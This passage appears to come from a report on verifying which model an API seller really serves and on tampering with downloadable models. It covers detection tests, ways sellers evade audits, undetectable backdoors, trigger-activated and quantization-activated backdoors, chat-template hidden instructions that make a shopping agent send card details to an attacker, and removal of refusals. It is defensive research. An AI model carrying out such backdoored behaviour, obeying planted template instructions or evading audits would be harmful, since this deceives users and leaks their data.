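where P_spec is the named model, P_alt the substitute, and p the share of requests answered honestly. A provider who raises p becomes harder to catch but also saves less. At one request in twenty, the saving is at most 5% of the cost of running the model, so a provider who wants to save most of the cost has to substitute at a rate that a modest audit would detect.

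That protection disappears if the provider can recognise an audit. It could match incoming prompts against known benchmark questions, or notice the same prompt arriving 2,500 times, and send those requests to the real model. The auditor's ε is then zero however much the provider cheats other customers, and more queries don't help. Choosing prompts that are more sensitive to tampering may make this worse. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) proves that the more an audit query's sensitivity exceeds that of genuine inputs, the easier the two are to tell apart. An auditor can instead use prompts from their own ordinary work, spread over time, which Gao and colleagues' test allows. Those prompts will usually be less sensitive, so the auditor will need a larger sample.

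Finally, the provider can withhold token probabilities. Some APIs report how likely the model thought each token was, usually as a logarithm. In the example, an honest request would show 0.8 beside answer A and a substituted one would show 0.4, so the auditor could detect the substitution from a single substituted request. For 80% power, the auditor would need six queries if the provider substituted one request in four, and 32 if it substituted one in twenty. Without the probabilities, the auditor would need 109 and about 2,500. But a missing probability field is weak evidence of cheating, because Cai and colleagues report that several major providers restricted this kind of information after researchers showed that it could reveal a model's full output distribution. Providers can also make substitution harder to detect by not disclosing the temperature, since they can then blame poor benchmark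 scores on a high setting.

### Why honest hardware gives varying answers

An honest server's reported probability varies in practice, though the calculation with token probabilities assumed it was always exactly 0.8. The server's answers also vary, even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers handle requests in batches, and their software changes the order of additions with the size of the batch. So a customer's result depends slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that slight difference can change which one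 ranks first, and the rest of the answer then continues from different text.

Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that fixes the order of additions regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, that software took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26, so a host has a reason not to use it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the type and number of chips also changed temperature-zero results, though the variation nearly vanished when the model calculated with 32-bit numbers.

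Exact comparison with a reference copy therefore doesn't work as a test. When Cai and colleagues compared several services with their own machines on 100 prompts at temperature zero, the outputs never matched exactly. They still considered token probabilities the strongest evidence available from software alone. A later abstract of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, however, concludes that this variation makes such methods fail in production and recommends hardware that can certify which model it is running.

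Comparing distributions avoids the problem of exact matching, but honest providers' output distributions may differ slightly. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) therefore use a composite null hypothesis, which covers all the legitimate ways of serving the model rather than one exact distribution. Gao and colleagues did this on a small scale by flagging a service only if it differed from the model at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, which somewhat reduces the test's statistical power.

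A broader definition of an honest host also makes cheating harder to detect. If honest hosts in the example gave answer A between 78% and 82% of the time, a provider substituting one request in twenty would fall within that range, and repeating the prompt would never expose it. Statistical tests can show that an 8-bit copy answers differently from the original, but someone still has to decide whether it counts as the named model or the customer was entitled to the original.

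### Hidden behaviour in downloaded weights

A user who downloads a model can inspect every weight as well as test its answers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some models, even careful inspection and testing would not reveal all tampering.

Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier performs well in every test, but the firm holds a secret key that it can use to alter a few digits of any application so that the bank approves it. Formally, an honest training procedure returns a classifier h that outputs +1 or −1, while the dishonest procedure returns a classifier h̃ and a key. The key's owner can use it to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key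 can distinguish h̃ from h.

The first theorem covers a user who can only query the model. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that such a user cannot detect. The construction adds a checker for digital signatures alongside the original classifier. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the classifier's output only if the signature is valid. To find an input that triggers the backdoor, the user would have to forge a signature. Someone who reads the weights may still notice the checker, because the construction does not hide it.

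The second theorem is the relevant one for downloaded models because it covers a user who has all the weights and the training data. It concerns a procedure called Random Fourier Features, which draws a network's first layer at random and trains only the output layer. The attacker runs this procedure as specified but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would be as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers depends on the difficulty of these problems. A related construction, for a network with a different type of unit, relies on the difficulty of finding a small, densely connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph.

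Both of these white-box constructions need a single hidden layer with random weights, whereas an ordinary language model has many layers, all trained. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that there is also no known distribution of clean weights with which to compare a pre-trained model's, and the proof needs one as its starting point. The theorem therefore does not show that ordinary language models can contain undetectable backdoors, or that any particular download has one. Even where the theorem applies, an undetectable backdoor need not be powerful. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in the lattice-based construction an outsider can find equally good or better adversarial inputs without the key.

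Later work has extended the result, but only under conditions that ordinary language models don't meet. Bogdanov and colleagues prove undetectability for deep networks whose first layer is random and never trained. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but assumes that the honest developer also scrambles the model with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for hiding how a program works. This technique is still far too inefficient for practical use.

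*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, provided that the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. Such structure is easier to imagine in a numerical prediction than in a chatbot's reply.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned training examples cannot give a backdoor cryptographic protection. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. The defender still has to obtain those examples, which is hard if triggers are rare.

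Someone who repackages a model, however, can edit its weights directly as well as poison its training data. The closest equivalent to the 2022 theorem for ordinary language models relies on such edits. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes an earlier construction that builds cryptographic functions into a transformer, the standard design for language models. Even an outsider who has all the weights has no efficient way to trigger the backdoor. But the construction does not fully hide its presence, so an inspector might find the extra circuit and still be unable to discover what triggers it.

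## Laboratory tests of methods for identifying a remote model

An auditor who tests a live reseller usually cannot find out whether the verdict was right. In a laboratory, researchers set up the endpoint themselves, so they know which model is behind it and can count a method's errors.

### Six endpoints with known models

Zhang and colleagues built such a testbed to check the two methods they used in their audit of resellers. Three honest endpoints served GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-Reasoner under their own names. Three others used the same names but ran something else:

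- "GPT-5" was GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model from another developer.
- "Gemini 2.0 Flash" was the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- "DeepSeek-Reasoner" was DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason before it answers.

The two methods were LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool, and Model Equality Testing, the two-sample test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin. The researchers sent 100 queries to each endpoint for LLMmap and used a separate set of 600 requests for the two-sample test.

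| | LLMmap | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 96.00% | 88.33% |
| Honest endpoints wrongly flagged | 3.00% | 4.67% |
| Substitutions missed | 5.00% | 18.67% |

A flag's reliability also depends on how common model substitution is. If one endpoint in ten were substituting a different model, these error rates imply that about 78% of LLMmap's flags and about 66% of the two-sample test's flags would be correct.

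The testbed probably overstates how well LLMmap detects substitutions. Zhang and colleagues modelled the three substitutions on ones that LLMmap had apparently found at live resellers, so LLMmap's database already contained every substitute. The test was unlikely to include any kind of substitution that LLMmap tends to miss.

### How LLMmap works

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, designed the tool for security testers who want to know which model is running inside an application. It works in four steps:

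1. The tester sends eight fixed questions. Pasquini and colleagues chose them from about 50 candidates by searching for a combination that separated models well. The candidates included questions about the model's origin ("Who created you?"), harmful requests that most models refuse, ethical questions such as "Is racism wrong?", and sentences that mix several languages.
2. A ready-made embedding model turns each question and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists.
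3. A small neural network, with about 8 million weights, combines the eight question-and-answer pairs into a signature of 384 numbers.
4. The program compares the signature with those of known models and reports the closest. An alternative version skips the database and picks directly from a fixed list of models.

A model's answers about its identity can help to identify it even when they are false, as long as they are consistent. Answers from SOLAR-10.7B, an open-weight model, identify it as GPT-3, and those from Qwen2-7B name DeepMind as its developer. Such mistakes probably come from training on other models' outputs. The wording of refusals also differs between models.

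An application's hidden instructions and temperature setting also change the answers. Pasquini and colleagues therefore collected answers from each model under 75 configurations and trained the network to give a model the same signature in all of them. They tested it on configurations not used in training.

The fixed-list version identified 42 models with 95.3% accuracy, and with about 90% accuracy from just the first three questions. The database version reached 91%, or 81.2% for a model that was in the database but was not used to train the network. The 81.2% figure matters most for new releases, since users can add a model's signature to the database without retraining.

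Closely related models are harder to tell apart. LLMmap's fixed-list version did worst on Meta's Llama 3 70B, which it tended to confuse with a fine-tuned derivative called Smaug. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested LLMmap on tracing derived models to their parents. LLMmap ranked the right parent first in only 5 of 22 cases and among the top three in 11.

### Why the two methods miss different things

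LLMmap is trained to ignore an application's settings, so it is poorly suited to detecting a seller who serves the right model with bad settings. It also reports the closest known model even when the true one is missing from its database. Pasquini and colleagues added a separate check for such cases, which was right about 82% of the time.

Model Equality Testing doesn't need a list of possible substitutes, because it only compares the service's answers with reference answers from the named model. In principle it can detect changed settings as well as changed weights. But it can't identify the substitute, and with a limited sample it often lacks the statistical power to detect one.

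Zhang and colleagues suggest that the test misses substitutes whose answers are statistically close to the original's, such as neighbouring versions. Their figures support this only weakly. The test missed Gemini 2.5 Flash 21% of the time when it replaced 2.0 Flash, but it also missed the small GLM model 18% of the time when that replaced GPT-5. The number of samples and the choice of prompts probably matter at least as much as how closely the models are related.

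Its false-alarm rate of 4.67% is close to the 5% the researchers set in advance. That rate holds only if the reference and the service handle text identically. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, the two-sample test flagged one host's copy of Mistral 7B every time because the host dropped the space at the start of each answer. When the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the copy 21% of the time.

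### Quantized copies defeat most text tests

The CISPA testbed contained no quantized models. Cai and colleagues tried several methods that use only text on 8-bit copies of open-weight models.

Researchers first trained classifiers to recognise which version of a model had written an answer, using 10,000 training samples for each version of four models. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, about the 50% expected from guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate at telling unrelated models apart, and around 80% accurate at telling larger and smaller models of one series apart.

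Asking the model about itself worked no better. Across 500 attempts per model, the answers gave at most the family name and the developer. Direct questions about size or precision succeeded less than 5% of the time. A seller can also interfere with the answers by adding a hidden instruction. The instruction "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI" made three other models much harder to identify this way.

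The two-sample test detected the 8-bit copy of the smaller model less than 20% of the time. It did better on a larger model, but not when the provider mixed the substitute's answers with the original model's. When one answer in five came from the substitute, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more than its false-alarm rate.

Benchmark scores hardly changed either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.84%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the copy scored higher, 33.21% against 29.55%. The clearest loss was on competition mathematics, where the smaller Llama 3 8B fell from 20.43% to 15.24% when quantized. A benchmark might therefore detect some quantized copies, but an auditor would have to know in advance which benchmark to run.

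Cai and colleagues argue that token probabilities can reveal even quantization, but they give only plotted examples and no error rate. The plots compare the first 20 tokens of an answer across different software and two types of graphics chip, and show small discrepancies even when the model is the same. The method also requires providers to return token probabilities. In March 2025, seven of the 11 providers they surveyed returned some, while Anthropic, Amazon's Bedrock, Mistral and Nebius returned none.

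### Getting more from each query

The rank-based test mentioned in the theory section uses a local copy of the model to judge how typical each of the service's answers is. Its developers compared it with the two-sample test, giving each test 100 answers from the service. They varied the share of requests sent to a substitute model from none to all and averaged each test's detection rate over that range. A test that raised alarms at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

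| Substitute | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B at 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank-based test is better at 4 bits, though sometimes only slightly, and neither test is much use at 8 bits. Both did well when the seller had added a hidden instruction meant to disable the model's refusals, with the rank-based test scoring between 0.86 and 0.90 and the two-sample test between 0.75 and 0.82. The rank-based test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data, but it requires 10,000 short answers from the local copy for each audit.

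*KBF* (2026) tests closed models with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where it gives a stable answer but a cheaper model often gives a different one. The reference answers came from the official API. Across 16 commercial endpoints from eight model families, the method detected all 155 substitutions that the paper classed as economically relevant and flagged none of the 16 honest controls. With only 16 controls, though, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17% at 95% confidence.

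If a service returns token probabilities, an auditor can monitor it cheaply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token of output many times and average the logarithm of each candidate token's probability, which smooths out random variation between requests. This detected a single step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. Because the method detects changes over time, it can't catch a seller that has served the wrong model from the first day unless the auditor also has measurements from a trusted copy.

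To detect sellers who substitute another model for only some requests, Mei and colleagues look at individual unlikely answers instead of the average. An honest host's unusual settings shift the whole batch of answers, whereas occasional substitution adds a few that are very unlikely under the named model. Their test outperformed adapted versions of the rank-based and two-sample tests at the same tolerance for honest variation.

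### Recomputing part of the work

If the host cooperates, an auditor with the weights can check the computation itself. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this with activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates to produce each token. Once every 32 tokens, the host records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and packs them into 258 bytes. The auditor later runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and checks that the same large activations appear. The method uses the largest values because rounding errors affect them least.

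The auditor's pass takes much less time than generating the answer did, because the model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once. Recording the activations takes the host 0.26 milliseconds per token, and one check takes 81 milliseconds. By contrast, Ong and colleagues estimate that zkLLM, a system that produces a cryptographic proof of the same computation, would take about 23 days to generate the proof for a 2,000-token answer.

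In their tests, honest runs on different chips and software produced at most 28 values out of 128 that differed in order of magnitude from the auditor's. With a hidden instruction added to the prompt, at least 67 differed, and with the wrong model, at least 125. A threshold of 38 therefore separated all the cases without error. They chose the threshold after seeing the honest runs, which makes the lack of false alarms weaker evidence, although the gap between 28 and 67 is wide. The margin was small for 8-bit computation, and they did not expect to detect it reliably across different hardware.

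A host can also evade the check by generating the answer with a small model and then running the large one over the finished text to produce valid activations. The host still has to run the large model once, but processing existing text is cheaper than generating it.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, close this loophole by checking how the host chose each token. A computer's random choices depend on a starting number called a seed. If the host and the auditor use the same seed, the auditor can calculate which token the named model should have picked:

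1. The trusted copy gives every possible next token a score.
2. The auditor adds the random noise that the seed produces. The token with the highest total is the one an honest host should have returned.
3. If the host returned another token, the auditor measures how far its total fell short, and averages these gaps over many tokens.

When a host is honest, more than 98% of tokens match exactly, and when they differ the gap is usually small. The method distinguished hosts running 4-bit copies from honest hosts almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that a host was storing the model's working memory of the conversation at 8 bits. Another version compares compressed activations and needs only two tokens to detect a 4-bit model, but it has the same loophole as TOPLOC.

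Karvonen and colleagues also tried to fool the tests by adjusting a quantized model's temperature until its tokens had the same average likelihood as the original's. A simple likelihood test then did little better than guessing, but the seeded test still worked.

The full check requires the host to accept a seed and disclose how it samples tokens. Without this, an auditor can request answers at temperature zero, where there is no randomness to reproduce. This already works with hosts of open-weight models, but a dishonest host could serve the real model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other temperatures.

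*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) tests a method in which the host commits in advance to a record of the model's internal features, and the auditor opens random parts of it. The researchers tested 17 attackers, some of which trained the substitute to imitate the right features. On a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, the method detected the strongest black-box attackers with a margin of at least 2.78 times. A host could still pass by running the named model to produce the record, but it would then have to do the computation it was trying to avoid.

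All of these checks need the model's weights, so a relay's customer can't use them on GPT or Claude. The developer of a closed model could use them to check its own cloud partners.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the machine's owner. Software inside it can process data that the owner can't read or alter. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed report that identifies the software it started.

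Cai and colleagues built an endpoint of this kind. A server processor from Intel or AMD runs the isolated system, and an Nvidia graphics chip with the same kind of protection runs the model. The chain of checks goes like this:

1. The processor measures the core of the operating system as it starts, and puts the result in the signed report.
2. A program covered by that measurement checks the rest of the disk, including the inference software.
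3. The inference software calculates a hash, a kind of checksum, of the weights and compares it with the expected one.
4. The software creates its own encryption key. The user checks the report and confirms that the connection uses this key, so that the host can't intercept the traffic.

Anyone can calculate the expected hash of an open-weight model from its published file. For a closed model, the hash shows that a name always refers to the same weights, but an outsider needs the developer's help to tell whether those weights are the right ones.

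The user still has to trust the hardware makers and the inference software. A program that passes attestation could still contain a hidden instruction or send prompts elsewhere, so Cai and colleagues require its source code to be public, but somebody still has to read it. A relay that forwards requests to a closed model has no weights to attest. Its customers would need an attestation from the company that runs the model, and an encrypted connection that the relay could forward but not decrypt.

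The measured cost was modest. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on a single Nvidia H100 chip with and without the protection:

| | Without protection | With protection | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for first token, 1 request | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Wait for first token, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second, 1 request | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 | 3% |

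The last row matters most to a busy host, because the host sells tokens. The test used a small model on one chip, so the overhead could differ for a model spread over many chips.

Nvidia builds the protection into its Hopper and Blackwell chips, so hosts with recent hardware already own much of what they need. They also have to set up attestation and publish their software. In 2025, Cai and colleagues saw adoption by providers as the main obstacle. It is unclear how many hosts offer attested models to ordinary customers in late 2026.

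### What each method requires

The choice of method depends mainly on what the auditor can get hold of.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Cost in the tests | What it caught | What it missed or cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | A database of signatures | 8 questions per identification | Swaps between known models | Close derivatives, changed settings |
| Model Equality Testing | Reference answers | 100 to 600 requests | Many whole-model swaps, hidden instructions | Most 8-bit copies, low rates of mixing |
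| Rank-based test | The weights | 100 requests and 10,000 local answers | Many 4-bit copies, fine-tuning, hidden instructions | Most 8-bit copies, closed models |
| Knowledge-boundary questions | Reference answers | Preparing questions for each model | All 155 swaps tested | Few honest controls |
| Token-probability tracking | Token probabilities over time | One output token per request | One step of fine-tuning | A model that was wrong from the start |
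| TOPLOC | The weights and the host's cooperation | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, one pass through the model | Wrong models, hidden instructions | Answers written by a smaller model |
| Seeded recomputation | The weights, and a shared seed or temperature zero | One pass through the model | 4-bit copies within 300 tokens | Selective cheating if the host refuses seeds |
| Trusted hardware | The host's cooperation, public software and a known hash | 3% of throughput on a busy server | Rules out swapped weights if the attestation is sound | Faults in the hardware or the approved software |

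A relay's customer can use only the methods that work without the weights or the seller's help, and these are worst at detecting small changes to the model. LLMmap or knowledge-boundary questions would be a sensible start for checking whether the whole model has been replaced. A customer of an open-weight host can do much better by renting a machine for an hour and recomputing some answers from the published weights at temperature zero.

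### Sellers who try to evade the test

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) distinguishes sellers who substitute another model without inspecting the traffic, sellers who recognise audit prompts and send them to the real model, and sellers who imitate the real model's answers. All three substituting endpoints in the CISPA testbed belong to the first group. Repeated sampling gives more precise error rates for those three swaps, but little information about other swaps and none about sellers who adapt.

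A seller can recognise LLMmap fairly easily because its default questions are public. Pasquini and colleagues tested a defence that replaced answers containing refusals or a model's name, which cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. Accuracy recovered to a comparable level when they switched to other kinds of question. An auditor with new questions therefore has an advantage until the seller learns to recognise those too.

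*CertClaim* (2026) measured this problem fairly directly for services that run coding agents. The researchers simulated a seller who claimed to offer Qwen3.5-27B but served a substitute, and who used the real model to answer some of the test prompts that the audit sent separately from coding sessions. When the real model answered half of those prompts, the detection rate fell to 15% for a 4-bit copy and 10% for a derivative designed to preserve the original's behaviour. The audit still caught a smaller Qwen model and a version fine-tuned for agent work every time, because it also examined ordinary coding sessions, where these two behaved differently from the real model. A seller could try to recognise those sessions as well and answer them with the real model.

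Imitation is harder to detect, since a good enough imitation would pass any test based on a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues accept that a sufficiently faithful surrogate could evade both of their methods. A seller would benefit from such a surrogate only if it cost less than the real model, and may find this easier to achieve by quantizing the original than by starting from a much smaller model.

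These evasions all help a dishonest seller pass the test, but they don't make an honest one fail. LLMmap's 3% false-alarm rate should therefore be a better guide to live resellers than its 5% miss rate. A pass is weak evidence of honesty if the seller had a motive to prepare for the test, but repeated matches to a particular cheaper model are still suspicious.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that providers' ordinary operations can change what a model name refers to, even when no one intends a substitution. If an official endpoint changes in October, a relay that faithfully forwards every request to it may fail a comparison with answers from September. Auditors of closed models therefore need to query the official endpoint and the relay at about the same time.

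## Laboratory tests of tampering with downloadable models

Developers mostly publish downloadable models at full precision. Volunteers then make quantized copies, usually in GGUF, a format that stores the weights and everything else a program needs to run the model in one file. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 89.5% of the quantized models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, use GGUF.

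Someone who repackages a model can tamper with it in four places:

| Place | What the attacker changes | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained numbers | When a prompt touches the edited topic or contains a trigger |
| Compressed version | The full-precision model, so that rounding its weights produces a harmful copy | When someone quantizes the model |
| Chat template | The small program that formats each conversation | When a message contains a trigger |
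| Code run on loading | Program instructions stored in the file | When the user opens the file |

Malicious code that runs when a model is loaded is ordinary malware, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends scanning for it as the first defence. In May 2024, a flaw was discovered in llama-cpp-python, a popular program for running GGUF files, that let a malicious template run any code on the user's machine. The program's developers fixed it by restricting what templates can do. Malware scanners look for dangerous code, so they don't detect harmful behaviour that comes from the model's weights.

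### Edited facts and hidden triggers

In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin, two employees of the security company Mithril Security, changed a single fact in GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. *PoisonGPT* describes how they used a published editing method to make the model name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon while still answering other questions normally. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h". According to the AI Incident Database, they stated on the page that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but not that they had altered it. Hugging Face disabled the page after they publicly revealed the tampering.

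Huynh and Hardouin compared the two models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found a 0.1% difference in accuracy. ToxiGen was unlikely to reveal a false claim about the moon. But any benchmark can detect an edited fact only if it includes a question about that fact, and no benchmark can cover every fact.

A backdoor is harder to find, since a tester is unlikely to hit on the trigger by chance. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models from six open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Some stopped refusing harmful requests when the token "pls" was added. Others needed no special word and turned negative whenever Elon Musk came up.

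The backdoors did not always work. The best refusal backdoor worked on 82% of harmful requests in Llama 3.1 8B but only 22% in Qwen3 4B. The Musk backdoor worked in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Average scores on four general benchmarks were within about 2.5% of a clean fine-tuned model's, so a buyer comparing scores would have noticed little difference.

Some triggers require nothing unusual from the user. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that does its job normally but also leaks login credentials if the system date is in 2026. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work showing that fine-tuning a model can itself activate a backdoor. A company could test such a model thoroughly, then unknowingly activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on company documents.

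### Models that turn harmful when quantized

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. If the permitted values are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, every weight between 0.3 and 0.5 becomes 0.4. Many slightly different models therefore produce the same quantized copy, and an attacker can use this to hide something.

In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues first fine-tuned a model to misbehave. They then worked out how far each weight could move without changing its rounded value. Finally, they trained the good behaviour back in while keeping every weight within its range. The full-precision model behaved well, but quantizing it brought back the harmful behaviour from the first step.

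Their method needs exact ranges, which are impractical to compute for the common GGUF formats. These formats choose the permitted values by optimising over a whole block of weights, so moving one weight may change how its neighbours round. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) found that approximate ranges were enough. In the basic version, the researchers let each weight move only towards its rounded value, which usually left the quantized copy much the same. By widening these ranges somewhat, they attacked nine GGUF formats at once.

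| Model and measure | Before the attack | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 3B: code free of the tested vulnerabilities | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| Phi-2: same measure | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% |
| Gemma 2B: answers mentioning McDonald's | 0% | 0.13% | 74.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: code free of the tested vulnerabilities | 71.5% | 100% | 11.3% to 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21.1% to 31.7% |
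| Llama 3.1 8B: answers mentioning McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 23.9% to 85.9% |

The first three rows come from the 2024 work, which used 8-bit copies for the code tests and a 4-bit copy for the advertising test. The ranges for Llama cover the nine GGUF formats. The attack made the full-precision models look safer than the originals on code, which could attract users. The 2024 code tests covered only the four types of Python vulnerability that the attack targeted, so the 97% figure for StarCoder doesn't apply to all the code it wrote.

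An honest volunteer who quantizes an attacker's model and uploads the result activates the attack unknowingly, so trusting the volunteer doesn't protect the user. But the attacker must first get their own full-precision model into circulation. A copy quantized directly from the developer's genuine weights is safe from this attack unless the developer is the attacker.

Testing the quantized copy itself would catch behaviour as frequent as that in the table. Another defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before rounding them. With the right amount, the share of secure code from Phi-2's 8-bit copy rose from 18.5% to 97.5%, and its benchmark scores did not drop substantially. With ten times as much noise, the full-precision model's score on a coding benchmark fell from 48.7% to 9.8%. The right amount differs between models, and Egashira and his colleagues found it by trial and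 error.

The attack also works unevenly with other quantization methods. When a small Qwen model was quantized with either of two methods outside GGUF, it still produced insecure code, but the advertising appeared in at most 1.3% of its answers. None of the models had more than 8 billion weights, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on the much larger models that hosts sell.

### Hidden instructions in chat templates

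An attacker can also tamper with a model's chat template without changing its weights. The template puts a conversation into the format the model needs, with marks that show where each speaker's turn begins. In a GGUF file, the template is a short program that can contain conditional instructions, such as adding certain text only if the user's message includes certain words.

*LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) described how an attacker could insert hidden instructions by altering a model's template. Fogel first demonstrated this on one model, according to Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation*. For a 2026 study, he and researchers at Fujitsu tested 18 models from seven families. They asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions, with a clean or altered template and with or without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". When the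 prompt contained the phrase, the altered template added an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers.

Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when both the altered template and the phrase were present. With only one of them, it changed by 1.7 percentage points on average. The wrong answers sounded reasonable. For example, one model said that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest. In another test, the template made models include a web address chosen by the attacker in about 90% of answers, or 81% when the address was hidden in a comment that a web page would not display.

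Models can be expected to obey such an instruction, since developers train them to follow instructions in that position. The attack requires fewer than ten added lines and no training, and users type the trigger of their own accord. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that also requires no training.

The consequences are worse when the model controls other software. Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent a poisoned copy of Qwen3 14B that was triggered by the words on a checkout form. In all four triggered runs, the agent sent the card number, security code and address to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as usual. In three runs that never reached the checkout, it sent nothing.

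On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61% of cases with Mistral 8B, 69% with GPT-OSS 20B and 19% with Qwen3 8B. Qwen often kept to the user's task or ran out of tokens while reasoning, so its lower figure isn't evidence that it detected the attack. Defences that mark outside content as untrusted made little difference, because the template places the hidden instruction among the trusted ones. In a second benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate against Mistral from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

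Fogel and colleagues uploaded poisoned files to Hugging Face, and the site's security scans did not flag them. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models at home, but neither had committed to a fix before publication.

A careful user is much more likely to detect tampering in a template than in a model's weights, because a template is readable text and comparing it line by line with the developer's version exposes any addition. But companies often change templates for good reasons, such as adding safety rules, so this comparison would produce many false alarms on a large site. The researchers also suggest scanning for templates that check the user's words and then insert an instruction. Such a scan would have flagged both of the poisoned files they checked, though an attacker could disguise the pattern.

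### Deliberate removal of refusals

People who strip a model of its refusals usually advertise the change, often by putting "uncensored" in the name. Unlike with a backdoor, the buyer gets what was advertised, and the risk is mainly to other people.

Refusals are fairly easy to remove because they can depend on a small part of what happens inside a model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) measured the average difference between a model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. This difference is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of change across the activations. The chat models originally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the pattern as the models ran made them refuse less often and give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

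Later work suggests that refusal depends on more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds different directions for 11 categories of refusal, and removing one direction leaves some components in place. According to research summarised in *Minionese* (2026), a model can still represent a request as harmful internally after it has stopped refusing. So a model that its publisher calls uncensored may still refuse some requests.

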